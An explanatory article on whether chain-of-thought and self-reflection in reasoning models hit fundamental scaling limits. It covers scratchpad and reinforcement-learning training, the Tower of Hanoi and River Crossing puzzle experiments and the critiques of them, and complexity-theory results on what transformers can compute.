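# Limits to scaling chain-of-thought and self-reflection in reasoning models

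## Reasoning models and the claim that they stop scaling

A reasoning model is a language model trained, mainly by reinforcement learning, to write a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google soon had their own. These models do far better than their predecessors at mathematics and programming, and up to a point they do better the longer they write. In the dispute over that limit, some researchers hold that past a certain level of problem difficulty, more steps and more checking stop helping, for reasons that bigger models and longer chains of steps will not remove.

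### One pass per token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. A sampling program picks one token according to those probabilities and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once, including those it has generated.

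Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks built from a stack of layers. Each layer combines information from earlier positions in the text and passes the result to the next layer. The number of layers is fixed, so the token after "the capital of France is" gets the same depth of computation as the token after a hard integral. A longer text takes more arithmetic per layer, because each layer processes all of it, but the number of operations that can build on one another does not grow. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) attributed at least part of language models' trouble with algorithms to this fixed depth, since the model had only one pass to solve a problem, however hard it was.

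Take their example, 29 + 57. A model that answers directly has to write the 8 of 86 first. But 2 + 5 is 7, and the 8 is right only because 9 + 7 makes 16 and carries a 1. So before it writes anything the network has to add the units, find the carry and add the tens, all in one pass. In a sum of twenty digits the first digit of the answer can depend on the last digits of the question. Nye and colleagues let the model write its working to what they called a scratchpad, in effect like this:

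```
units: 9 + 7 = 16, write 6, carry 1
tens:  2 + 5 + 1 = 8, write 8, carry 0
answer: 86
```

Each line now needs only one small sum and the carry from the line above, which the model can read from the text it has already written. Longer numbers add more lines without making any line harder. Nye and colleagues trained models on sums of up to eight digits and tested them on sums of nine and ten. Without a scratchpad, even the largest model in the experiment, with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), failed completely on the longer sums. With a scratchpad, accuracy on those sums rose steadily with model size. A shallow network can in principle do long addition, since hardware adders work out carries in parallel, so the models failed at least partly because of what they had learned.

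The written steps here give the model more passes through the network and store intermediate results for later passes to use. Nye and colleagues also expected the steps to keep small numerical errors from accumulating, because the model has to write a definite digit. But if that digit is wrong, every later step still uses it as input.

### From scratchpads to reinforcement learning

Nye's models mostly learned to show their working from training examples that included it. Within about two months, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got a similar effect with no extra training. They put eight worked examples before the question, and a large model imitated them. They called the intermediate steps a chain of thought. When asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more, the model hit on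 27 when answering directly but got the correct answer, 9, when it wrote out the steps. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the method more than doubled the accuracy of the largest models. It didn't help small models, which wrote fluent but illogical chains.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the gain from chain-of-thought came only from extra forward passes by having the model write a row of dots in place of the steps. Accuracy was about the same as with no steps. Putting the chain after the answer did not help either, so in those models both the content of the steps and their position before the answer mattered. They also read 50 chains that had ended in a wrong answer and judged 46% of them almost correct, with one mistake such as a calculator error or a missing step.

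Prompting gets a model to imitate worked solutions, whereas reinforcement learning can reward it for any reasoning that leads to right answers. OpenAI trained o1 this way. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that o1's accuracy on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam, rises with both training compute and test-time compute, the computation spent answering a question. The earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 problems and o1 solved 74%. Using more test-time compute to generate many answers per problem raised o1's score to 83% with a majority vote over 64 answers, and to 93% with a learned scoring function that ranked 1,000 answers. The compute axis in OpenAI's plots is logarithmic, so steady gains in accuracy require ever larger increases in compute.

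OpenAI did not publish the training method. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published theirs. They took a base model, gave it questions with known answers, and had it make 16 attempts at each. A verifier, meaning anything that judges whether an answer or step is correct, scored the attempts; here it was a plain program that compared final answers or ran code against tests. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its weight in the update is

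$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

and training makes the tokens of above-average attempts more likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 are right, and right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. Each right attempt then gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, no attempt stands out from the mean, and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question.

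Training did not specify how the model should reason or for how long. Over 10,400 training steps, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of thought grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. The model also began to self-reflect, checking and revising its earlier steps without any outside information. In the paper's best-known passage, an intermediate version breaks off in the middle of an equation with "wait" and starts again. Use of that word rose suddenly during training. The frequency of "wait" is evidence that the model writes text that looks like checking, but not that the checks catch mistakes. Self-reflection also had a source in earlier training, since Guo and colleagues report that the base model's training data included a good deal of worked reasoning from the web.

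Chain-of-thought reasoning is hard to avoid in the leading models of late 2026. Thinking, the companies' term for it, is always on in Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. The model determines when and how much to think, and the customer picks one of five effort levels. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes a similar effort setting for GPT-6 Astra, which has no option to answer without reasoning. Both models have context windows of about a million tokens, according to Anthropic and to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and can write up to 128,000 tokens in one response, compared with 512 for Nye's largest model. At Anthropic's price of $40 per million output tokens, a response of the maximum length would cost about $5.

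A limit on one chain of thought does not necessarily limit the whole system, because these models do not depend on a single chain. GPT-6 Astra can keep reasoning while a tool runs, and can divide work among subagents, which are other instances of a model working in parallel. Anthropic observed Claude Fable 5.2, at higher effort levels, starting subagents to review its own work.

The rule of fixed computation per token may also have an exception. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that Astra would use "recurrent depth". In published designs of that name, the network runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token. This is a form of latent reasoning, multi-step computation inside the network that never appears as text.

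### The claim

The best-known statement of the claim is *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025). They gave reasoning models puzzles of adjustable size and reported that accuracy collapsed to nearly zero above a certain size. Near that size the models wrote less, even though they had tokens left, and when they failed they had often stuck with an early mistake. The group took this as a sign of a "fundamental scaling limitation in the thinking capabilities of current reasoning models".

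In its strongest form, the claim has three parts. The first is that longer chains of thought stop raising accuracy beyond some difficulty. The second is that self-reflection does not fix this, because a model that cannot find the right step often cannot recognise a wrong one either. The third is that the cause lies in the method, so more parameters, training and tokens will shift the point of failure without removing it. The first two parts are observations that anyone can repeat on a given model, but the third is an inference, and most of the argument is about it. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking (2025)*, a reply to the Apple group, attributes the results largely to output limits and faulty scoring, and concludes that they "do not support claims about fundamental reasoning limitations".

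People hope to learn from this debate whether reasoning models are a step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work a person can do. *o1 a technical primer* holds that trading test-time compute for better decisions "removes one of the last hard barriers to AGI". If the third part of the claim is right, that barrier is still there. Whether the models "really" reason is a separate question, since a system could hit a ceiling either way. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science on that question as "far from settled".

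### Four meanings of "fundamental limit"

People use "fundamental" for at least four kinds of limit, and evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

The strictest kind of limit is on what anything can compute. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever halt, and some solvable problems need a number of steps that grows exponentially with their size. Only a proof can establish such a limit, which then also applies to people and ordinary software. A model's failure on a puzzle that a ten-line program solves therefore cannot be due to this kind of limit, unless the answer is too long to write out. Gilpin (2026), in *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, comes close to an argument from computation. He finds that reasoning models linger near almost-correct solutions, especially on harder tasks, and calls the slowdown an inevitable consequence of problem hardness.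 That would explain why hard problems take longer, but not why a model stops with most of its tokens unused.

A limit of the transformer architecture would be narrower. It would be a task that no transformer of a given size could do, however it was trained, but that another kind of machine could. A proof would establish such a limit if it accounted for the chain of thought, since writing out steps changes what the network can compute. Without a proof, researchers can train a model directly on the task and see whether it improves. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Yiu, 2026) offers both kinds of evidence for state tracking, which means keeping an exact record of a situation as a sequence of operations changes it. Across twelve models, unaided accuracy fell below 50% between 19 and 31 operations. On one state-tracking test, the models scored 17–42% with written reasoning alone and 76–94% with tools.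 Extra training on chains of ideal length added less than three percentage points, which Yiu takes as support for an architectural ceiling.

That last result comes from the right sort of test, but it shows only that one training recipe failed. Yiu's mathematical bound depends on modelling assumptions, and Yiu says that total memory capacity is not the limiting factor. The range of 19 to 31 also does not apply to every task, since Shojaee and colleagues saw a model from early 2025 make about 100 correct moves in a row in one of their puzzles. They had access to most of their models only through the companies' interfaces and could not inspect the internals, so their experiments cannot distinguish a limit of architecture from a limit of training.

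A training limit is one where the architecture could do the task but present training methods don't produce a model that does. If a ceiling moves when the training changes, it is probably this kind of limit. In a small example from DeepSeek's run, Guo and colleagues doubled the length allowed for each attempt from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 after 8,200 steps, and both accuracy and chain length jumped. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) gives a larger example. It reports that some recent models keep improving when they spend more compute on a task than they did on tasks in training, which it calls compute extrapolation. Where earlier models stopped improving at about their training budget, the training was probably the cause.

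Another useful measurement is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If the base model, given enough attempts, solves everything the reasoning model solves, then reinforcement learning has made correct answers more frequent without enabling the model to solve new problems. Training also depends on checkable answers. Michael Saxon, a researcher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told IEEE Spectrum in 2025 that this is why developers had trained reasoning models mainly on mathematics, code and logic puzzles. Guo and colleagues call tasks without a reliable verifier, such as writing, an open challenge for their method. More compute alone would not remove that limit, though a better verifier might.

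The last kind of limit is diminishing returns, where a model could get further but the compute it needs rises faster than the benefit. The evidence for such a limit is the shape of the performance curve over a wide range of model sizes and budgets. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Eliassi-Rad, 2026) fitted such curves to a family of small models derived from DeepSeek-R1, on four classes of arithmetic and algorithmic problems. The chance of a correct answer fell roughly as $e^{-n/s}$, where $n$ is the size of the problem and a larger $s$ means slower decay. Doubling the model size increased $s$ but less than doubled it. Larger models did not systematically need fewer tokens for a problem of a given size.

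An exponential decline in accuracy has no point at which the model suddenly fails. It is also what one would expect if the model had a constant per-step error rate (the chance of getting the next step wrong when all earlier steps were right) and the number of steps grew in proportion to the size of the problem. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of a faultless chain drops to one half after 69 steps. This is the model's horizon length, the number of steps it can carry out in a row with a stated chance, usually 50%, of making no mistake. At an error rate of 0.1%, the horizon is 693 steps. On a plot that covers only a few hundred steps, the less accurate model seems to collapse and the other merely to weaken, though both follow the same law. It is uncertain how far this applies to current models, because Eliassi-Rad studied a family from early 2025 that DeepSeek made by training smaller models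 on R1's outputs.

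## The puzzle experiments behind the claim

Shojaee and colleagues turned to puzzles because they could not interpret their results on mathematics exams. They compared reasoning models with closely related models that answer without a long chain of thought, and gave both kinds the same number of tokens per problem. The two kinds had about the same pass@k on MATH-500, an older set of competition problems, but the reasoning models were ahead on the 2024 AIME and further ahead on the 2025 AIME. Human contestants scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, so it was probably easier, and harder problems probably don't explain why the reasoning models' lead grew between the two exams. The models nevertheless did worse on the 2025 exam, and the group suspected that the training data contained some of the older problems.

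A puzzle of adjustable size reduces this difficulty because its rules stay fixed while the solution gets longer. Some of the difficulty remains because the web is full of solutions to the best-known puzzles.

### Four puzzles, 25 answers each

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Checker Jumping starts with red checkers at one end of a row, blue checkers at the other and a gap between them. The two colours must swap places. A checker can slide into the gap or jump over one checker of the other colour, but it cannot move backwards. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top block of a stack.

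| Puzzle | Moves in the shortest solution for size $n$ | Where reasoning models had collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | $2^n - 1$ | 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ | 4 checkers of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | roughly proportional to $n$ | 3 pairs (11 crossings) |
| Blocks World | roughly proportional to $n$ | 30 blocks, for DeepSeek-R1 |

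Each model gave 25 answers for each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens per answer. A simulator played through the moves and recorded the first wrong one, which made the whole answer wrong. The solution did not have to be the shortest. The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, because the experimenters could read these models' chains of thought. They also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues added a third pair, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, for the NeurIPS version later in 2025.

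With only 25 answers, a collapse "to zero" means that the true success rate could still be up to 11%, at 95% confidence. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, objected that the paper gave no confidence intervals. The objection is fair for the medium-sized puzzles, where some of the gap between thinking and non-thinking models may be noise, but noise can't explain a fall from near-perfect scores to zero.

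### Collapse, and less thinking

On the smallest puzzles, the models without thinking matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, both kinds failed regardless of token budget, so thinking only delayed the collapse. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, took these results as further evidence that such models do not reason reliably beyond their training data (*A knockout blow for LLMs*, Communications of the ACM).

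The number of thinking tokens rose with puzzle size until near the size where accuracy collapsed, then began to fall. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues regard it as a limit on how far thinking scales. But measuring how much the models wrote doesn't show how they would have done if made to write more. Training may be the cause, since rewards like DeepSeek's don't reinforce persisting with problems the model never solves.

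*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, by a Spanish group (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), found the same fall in token use in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The group asked the model for the Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, with three to ten disks and ten trials at each size. From eight disks on, total tokens dropped, partly because an early mistake ended a trial. But tokens per request also dropped, and those do not depend on when the mistake comes. The group then had two copies of the model take turns, each continuing from the other's moves. Token use stayed high at every size, so a large puzzle does not automatically make the model write less. Despite the extra tokens, the pair had trouble from four disks up, and in most trials they moved disks back and forth, legally, without ever reaching the goal.

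Shojaee and colleagues also checked every complete solution Claude proposed while thinking. With one to four disks, Claude tended to find a correct solution early, then went on to try others, many of them wrong. With five to seven disks, later proposals were somewhat more accurate than earlier ones. With eight or more, hardly any proposal was correct at any point.

The group's own examples show how bad the checking could be. In one, a River Crossing puzzle with only two pairs, the system prompt included a correct solution to this exact puzzle to illustrate the answer format. Claude's chain of thought got through the first two crossings of that solution, then abandoned them over a rule violation that had not occurred. It ended with a five-move plan whose third crossing leaves an actor with the wrong agent, and declared that plan "Perfect!"

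Another example is weaker evidence than it looks. Claude found the three-move solution to a two-disk puzzle at once, then went through it six more times. The group presents this as wasted effort, but much of the repetition concerns a garbled line in the prompt, which left a disk out of the goal. A careful person would have stopped to consider that line too.

### Supplying the algorithm

In the most surprising experiment, Shojaee and colleagues gave the models a procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping in the prompt, so the models did not have to find a solution themselves. Accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The group concluded that the models have trouble carrying out steps as well as finding them.

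For Hanoi, that conclusion is sound but limited. The procedure was the textbook one: to move $n$ disks, move the top $n-1$ out of the way, move the largest, and move the $n-1$ back on top of it. The models could very likely already produce this procedure, so a lack of knowledge was probably not the problem. But it is awkward to follow by hand, because with eight disks the solver has to keep its place in up to eight nested calls. Shojaee and colleagues did not test a different rule that produces the same moves with almost nothing to remember. Under that rule, every other move takes the smallest disk one peg further in a fixed direction, and each move in between is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk alone.

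The Checker Jumping experiment is much weaker. Its prompt contained a backtracking search, which tries each possible move for each checker and goes back if a move leads nowhere. A model that follows this still has to do all the searching, so the experiment doesn't separate execution from problem-solving. *LEAD* (2026) uses a better design for the same two puzzles. Its prompts give the optimal strategy for each puzzle and require the model to write the resulting position after every move, so researchers can tell a badly chosen move from a badly updated board.

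### Did the models run out of room?

Critics replied within days. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) attributed the results to output limits and faulty scoring. Lawsen said the comment was mostly the work of Claude Opus. A Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens to write. An early draft assumed that the models rewrote the whole list of moves at every step, which would have filled the 64,000-token budget at about seven disks, close to where the models' performance collapsed. Readers pointed out that the models write the list only once, which puts the limit at 12 or 13 disks. The list for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the budget.

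Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit, but suggests that models cut their answers short anyway. As evidence, Lawsen cites output collected by a Twitter user, in which a model stops partway through a Tower of Hanoi solution "to avoid making this too long".

In the appendix to the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that the models make mistakes long before length could matter. With eight disks, the first error typically comes around move 40 of 255 (another passage of the appendix says around 50), and with ten disks, around move 100 of 1,023. A list that had only stopped early would contain no errors up to that point. The group does not report how many of the failed lists were legal but unfinished, so abbreviation may explain some of the failures.

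In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) independently repeated the test with up to eight disks, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models with and without thinking. They found the same collapse, and no answers were truncated even with a limit of only 30,000 tokens. Output limits therefore do not explain the failures at eight disks, although they do explain those at 13 and above. The revised paper leaves out everything above 12 disks.

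Khan and colleagues also put the output limit at 13 disks and say that this matches the failures in the Apple paper, but the models in that paper failed at eight or nine.

### Slips

Khan and colleagues also object that the Apple paper never compares its curves with those that a small, constant error rate per step would produce. This objection holds up better than their other one.

Shojaee and colleagues respond with an experiment on temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token. DeepSeek-R1 then collapsed at eight Hanoi disks, whereas with ordinary sampling it solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. In Blocks World, it collapsed at four blocks at temperature zero but solved 44.1% of the four-block puzzles with ordinary sampling. (Neither percentage is possible with 25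 samples, so these runs used a different number.) The group infers from these results that sampling is not the main cause of the collapse.

The objection still holds after the revision, because the experiment rules out unlucky draws but not slips. If the most probable token is wrong at one step in a hundred, a model at temperature zero will go wrong about that often, and at the same place every time.

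A fixed error rate doesn't fit everything in the paper either. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12, though the procedure is the same. It almost always solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but it could not solve the River Crossing puzzle with three pairs of actors and agents, which takes 11, and made its first error at about the fourth move. At the sizes where both versions of a model had collapsed, the version without thinking sometimes got further before its first mistake. Shojaee and colleagues guess that River Crossing puzzles with more than two pairs are rare on the web and that the models therefore saw few of them in training. If that is right, the size at which a model collapses depends at least as much on its training data as on the length of the solution.

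### Crossings with no solution

Lawsen's criticism was most clearly right about River Crossing. The original paper tested six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, a puzzle with no solution, and gave the models zero for not solving it. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed these cases, commenting that "the puzzle dynamics shift considerably" at six pairs. They point out that the models mostly failed from three pairs on, and that the three-pair puzzle is solvable.

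Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show that remaining failure when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave it only solvable cases. It had little trouble with a boat for two, the version on which the models Apple tested had collapsed at three pairs. It also reliably solved puzzles of up to 100 pairs with a boat for four.

The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because a boat for four makes planning unnecessary. Two pairs cross together, one pair brings the boat back, and two pairs cross again. Repeating this pattern for 197 crossings gets everyone over without separating anyone from their own agent. The result shows that the model could find the pattern and keep it up for a long time. The difficult cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, which have few solutions. Gemini used the most tokens on these and failed most often. Ten trials per case is enough to establish that contrast,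 but the group's explanation of it is muddled. The group says that puzzles with more than five pairs and a boat for three have more solutions, but by its own criterion they have none.

Even so, the finding weakens the general claim. A 2025 reasoning model that used the same basic method as the models Apple tested got past the three-pair limit, so that limit was specific to those models and their training.

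Lawsen also criticizes the Blocks World test because the original prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder than finding any solution, while the scoring accepted any. The revised paper removes the word "minimum" from the prompt, but its main text still gives the fewest moves as the objective. It is therefore hard to know how much of the Blocks World collapse came from models trying to find the shortest solution when any solution would have been accepted.

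### Asking for a program

Lawsen also asked several models for a short Lua program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 all did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no figures and admits running too few trials for proper statistics, but the result is easy to believe because the program is a few lines long and a standard exercise in programming courses.

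For that reason, Lawsen's result doesn't contradict the Apple paper. Shojaee and colleagues found that models fail even when given the procedure, and Lawsen found that models can write the procedure down. Both results are consistent with models knowing how to solve the puzzle but being unable to carry out the solution in text for hundreds of moves. The two sides disagree about whether this is a failure of reasoning. Lawsen calls writing the long list mere typing. Shojaee and colleagues compare a program to software that gets the right integrals for a student on an exam meant to test the student. They also doubt that a model that can't follow steps reliably could write complex code. Lawsen's experiment at least shows that a model can write correct code for a process it can't carry out step by step in text.

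Khan and colleagues ran a similar test with River Crossing. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed at five pairs with a three-person boat, and in some conversations called the puzzle logically impossible. When it could run Python, it solved that case. With 20 pairs and a four-person boat, its first plan was wrong, but it found the mistake by simulating the plan and switched to moving people in pairs. With the same tools, GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, submitted an invalid solution. These are individual conversations, so they show that such a recovery is possible but not how often it happens.

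### A few moves at a time

If models fail at Tower of Hanoi because the list of moves is too long, splitting the list up should help. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested this by asking for a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position the model had reached. Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed consistently from about eight disks. The group concludes that the difficulty comes from the puzzle's structure and only partly from the length of the output.

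The experiment is good evidence against an output limit, but it doesn't rule out slips. All 255 moves still have to be right, and the model cannot retry any of them. Splitting the task may even make it harder, because a solver that starts partway through has to work out which part of the procedure comes next.

Su and colleagues had the models solve the puzzle one move at a time. The model called a function to move a disk, and the program refused illegal moves. After each call, the model saw the new position and the full history, so it could not lose track of the disks or break the rules. Performance still collapsed at fewer disks than when the model wrote the whole list of moves at once. The models repeatedly returned to earlier positions, and with eight disks, they then repeated a sequence they had already tried from there about 40% of the time. As the number of disks grew, the models' choices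 became less like those of a perfect player and also less like those of a player who moves at random. Su and colleagues take this to mean that the models were following fixed habits that happen to be right for small puzzles.

Su and colleagues did the step-by-step runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 without thinking, and ran each setting once. They only suggest that reasoning models may behave in the same way. If reasoning models do, this would be important evidence, because it would mean that keeping track of the position is not the bottleneck.

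*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on a variant in which they had to give the first $c$ moves for ten disks. The disks' labels were in random order so that a memorised list of moves would not help. Accuracy collapsed as $c$ grew, much as in the Apple experiment. The decline fitted a model in which small random errors accumulate, which the paper treats as evidence that reasoning had not broken down.

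### Nine puzzles and newer models

The models in the Apple paper date from early 2025. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, on nine puzzles without tools. They kept Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing from the Apple paper and added others such as Sudoku, Rubik's Cube and Boolean satisfiability, which involves finding true-or-false values that meet a list of logical conditions. Each puzzle had five or six difficulty levels.

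All six models eventually failed on most of the puzzles, but at very different levels. Across all levels, GPT-5 Pro got about 80% of the puzzles right and Gemini 3 Pro over 70%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only model also in the Apple study, typically broke down between levels 1 and 3 on the puzzles with many constraints or many steps, while GPT-5 Pro broke down at level 5 or 6 on most puzzles. No model was best at everything. GPT-5 Pro solved the satisfiability problems up to level 6 but collapsed at level 4 of Hanoi, where Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 did not. Only Gemini 3 Pro passed level 4 of a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs, and only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the hardest Rubik's Cube.

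| Source | Model | How it had to answer | Result on the Tower of Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | whole list | near-perfect at 5 disks, near zero from 8 |
| Shojaee and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | whole list | 18.2% at 8 disks, near zero from 9 |
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | a few moves per request | fails consistently from about 8 disks |
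| Su and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, no thinking | one move per call | collapses at fewer disks than with the whole list |
| Utsho and colleagues | GPT-5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Kimi K2, Qwen Plus | whole list | collapse by level 4 |
| Utsho and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | whole list | no collapse at level 4 |

The last two rows are hard to compare with the others because Utsho and colleagues do not say how many disks a level stands for. They also do not say how many times they ran each puzzle. They set the token budget high enough to avoid cutting answers off at the lower levels but did not raise it for the higher ones, so Lawsen's objection about output limits applies fully to this study. Their "collapse" category includes answers that their program could not parse. The program that checks Checker Jumping accepts a jump over a checker of the same colour,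 which the rules forbid. Nearly every model failed Sudoku even at level 1, which may be as much because the answer had to be a string of 81 characters as because of the logic.

In the Tower of Hanoi, every extra disk doubles the number of moves, so by their own formula, small errors make even a solver with the right algorithm fail abruptly as the puzzle grows. This is also a problem for their interpretation that a model with a real algorithm should get gradually worse, and that an abrupt collapse points to shallow pattern-matching.

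The ranking of the models is more trustworthy than the thresholds, since all six faced the same puzzles and checks. GPT-5 Pro got much further than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out earlier the same year. Both sides of the dispute can accept that, because the claim of a built-in ceiling is consistent with better models failing later, as long as they still fail. All six models are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

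## What written steps let a transformer compute

The puzzle experiments don't show whether the models fail because of their architecture or their training. Proofs from complexity theory identify limits of the architecture that hold however a model is trained. This branch of computer science classifies problems by how the time, memory or hardware they need grows with the input size $n$. For transformers, the proofs establish limits on what a single pass can compute and show how far a chain of thought relaxes those limits.

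### Circuits of fixed depth

Most of these proofs model the transformer as a Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns input bits into an output bit. The circuit's size is its number of gates, which measures the total work. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so the work that has to happen in sequence is measured by the circuit's depth, the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

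A circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists consider families with one circuit for each input length $n$. The class AC0 contains the problems that a family can solve at constant depth with polynomially many gates, meaning no more than some fixed power of $n$. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. These gates make counting possible, so a TC0 family can decide parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. No AC0 family can do this.

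*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the arguments that connect transformers to circuits. One argument builds a small circuit for each operation in a layer and connects them. The hardest operation is attention, which combines information from different positions by taking a weighted average over up to $n$ of them. Majority gates can do this at constant depth. The number of layers doesn't grow with $n$, so the depth of the whole circuit doesn't either. If a transformer stores numbers with about $\log n$ bits and answers in one pass, it can therefore solve only problems in TC0. If the number of bits stays constant as $n$ grows, it can solve only problems in AC0.

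TC0 is a sizable class that includes multiplication and finding the median of a list. Computer scientists believe it leaves out much of P, the class of problems an ordinary program can solve in a polynomial number of steps. But nobody has proved that TC0 and P differ, so many claims about what a transformer can't compute in one pass depend on a conjecture.

### Shuffling five objects

The standard example is a long list of rearrangements of five objects. Suppose "2 3 1 4 5" means that the object in place 2 moves to place 1, the one in place 3 moves to place 2, the one in place 1 moves to place 3, and the others stay. With the running result written after each instruction, the work goes like this:

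```
start              A B C D E
apply 2 3 1 4 5    B C A D E
apply 1 2 3 5 4    B C A E D
apply 5 1 2 3 4    D B C A E
```

This task is pure state tracking. As with the scratchpad for addition, each line is easy to write from the line above, however long the list is.

Without the intermediate lines, the network has to combine all the instructions in one pass, and their order matters. If the last two instructions are swapped, the row ends as E B C D A. Adding a list of numbers is easier because the order makes no difference and the network can count how often each number occurs. In 1986 David Barrington proved that the five-object problem is as hard as any problem in NC1, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth grows with $\log n$. If one pass could solve it for lists of every length, TC0 would equal NC1, which few computer scientists expect. Five is the smallest number of objects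 for which this argument works.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on this task. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. With the running result written out, the models solved the task. The researchers also tried using the running results as extra training targets without letting the model read them back, but this didn't work well. The benefit came from having the intermediate results as input, and not just from richer training data.

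The theorem rules out a fixed-depth model that handles instruction lists of every length in one pass, but a large model might still handle a list of 1,000. A network can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing after ten rounds. Modern models have dozens of layers, which may be enough.

Chen, Peng and Wu proved, without relying on any conjecture, that a transformer with a given number of layers fails at a certain chain of function applications once the prompt is long enough. That length can far exceed any prompt used in practice. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) calculated that for a 28-layer model with 7 billion parameters, the guarantee begins only when the prompt length is a number with more than $10^{34}$ digits.

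Kurtulush then measured the effect of written steps on three open models. Written steps raised scores by 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, but by at most 4.6 on MMLU and ARC, two sets of mostly factual multiple-choice questions. We would expect this pattern if written steps help with sequential work. The results are weaker evidence for the complexity theory, because Kurtulush assigned the benchmarks to classes such as TC0 by rough judgement. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows as problems get larger, so a school problem with two to eight steps doesn't belong to any of them. The multiple-choice questions may also have been in the models' training data.

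### More steps, more power

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of steps it writes.

| Steps for an input of length $n$ | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC0 |
| about $\log n$ | only problems that need very little memory (about $\log n$ bits) |
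| proportional to $n$ | anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do in one reading, including the five-object shuffle |
| polynomial in $n$ | exactly the problems in P |

Their proof makes the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple device that reads and writes symbols on a long tape and can carry out any computation. Each written token records one step of the machine, including its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The text doesn't include the tape, so the transformer has to work out which symbol the machine will read next. It adds up all the moves so far to find the current position, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up what it wrote. Attention can do each of these lookups, so the transformer needs only one pass per step.

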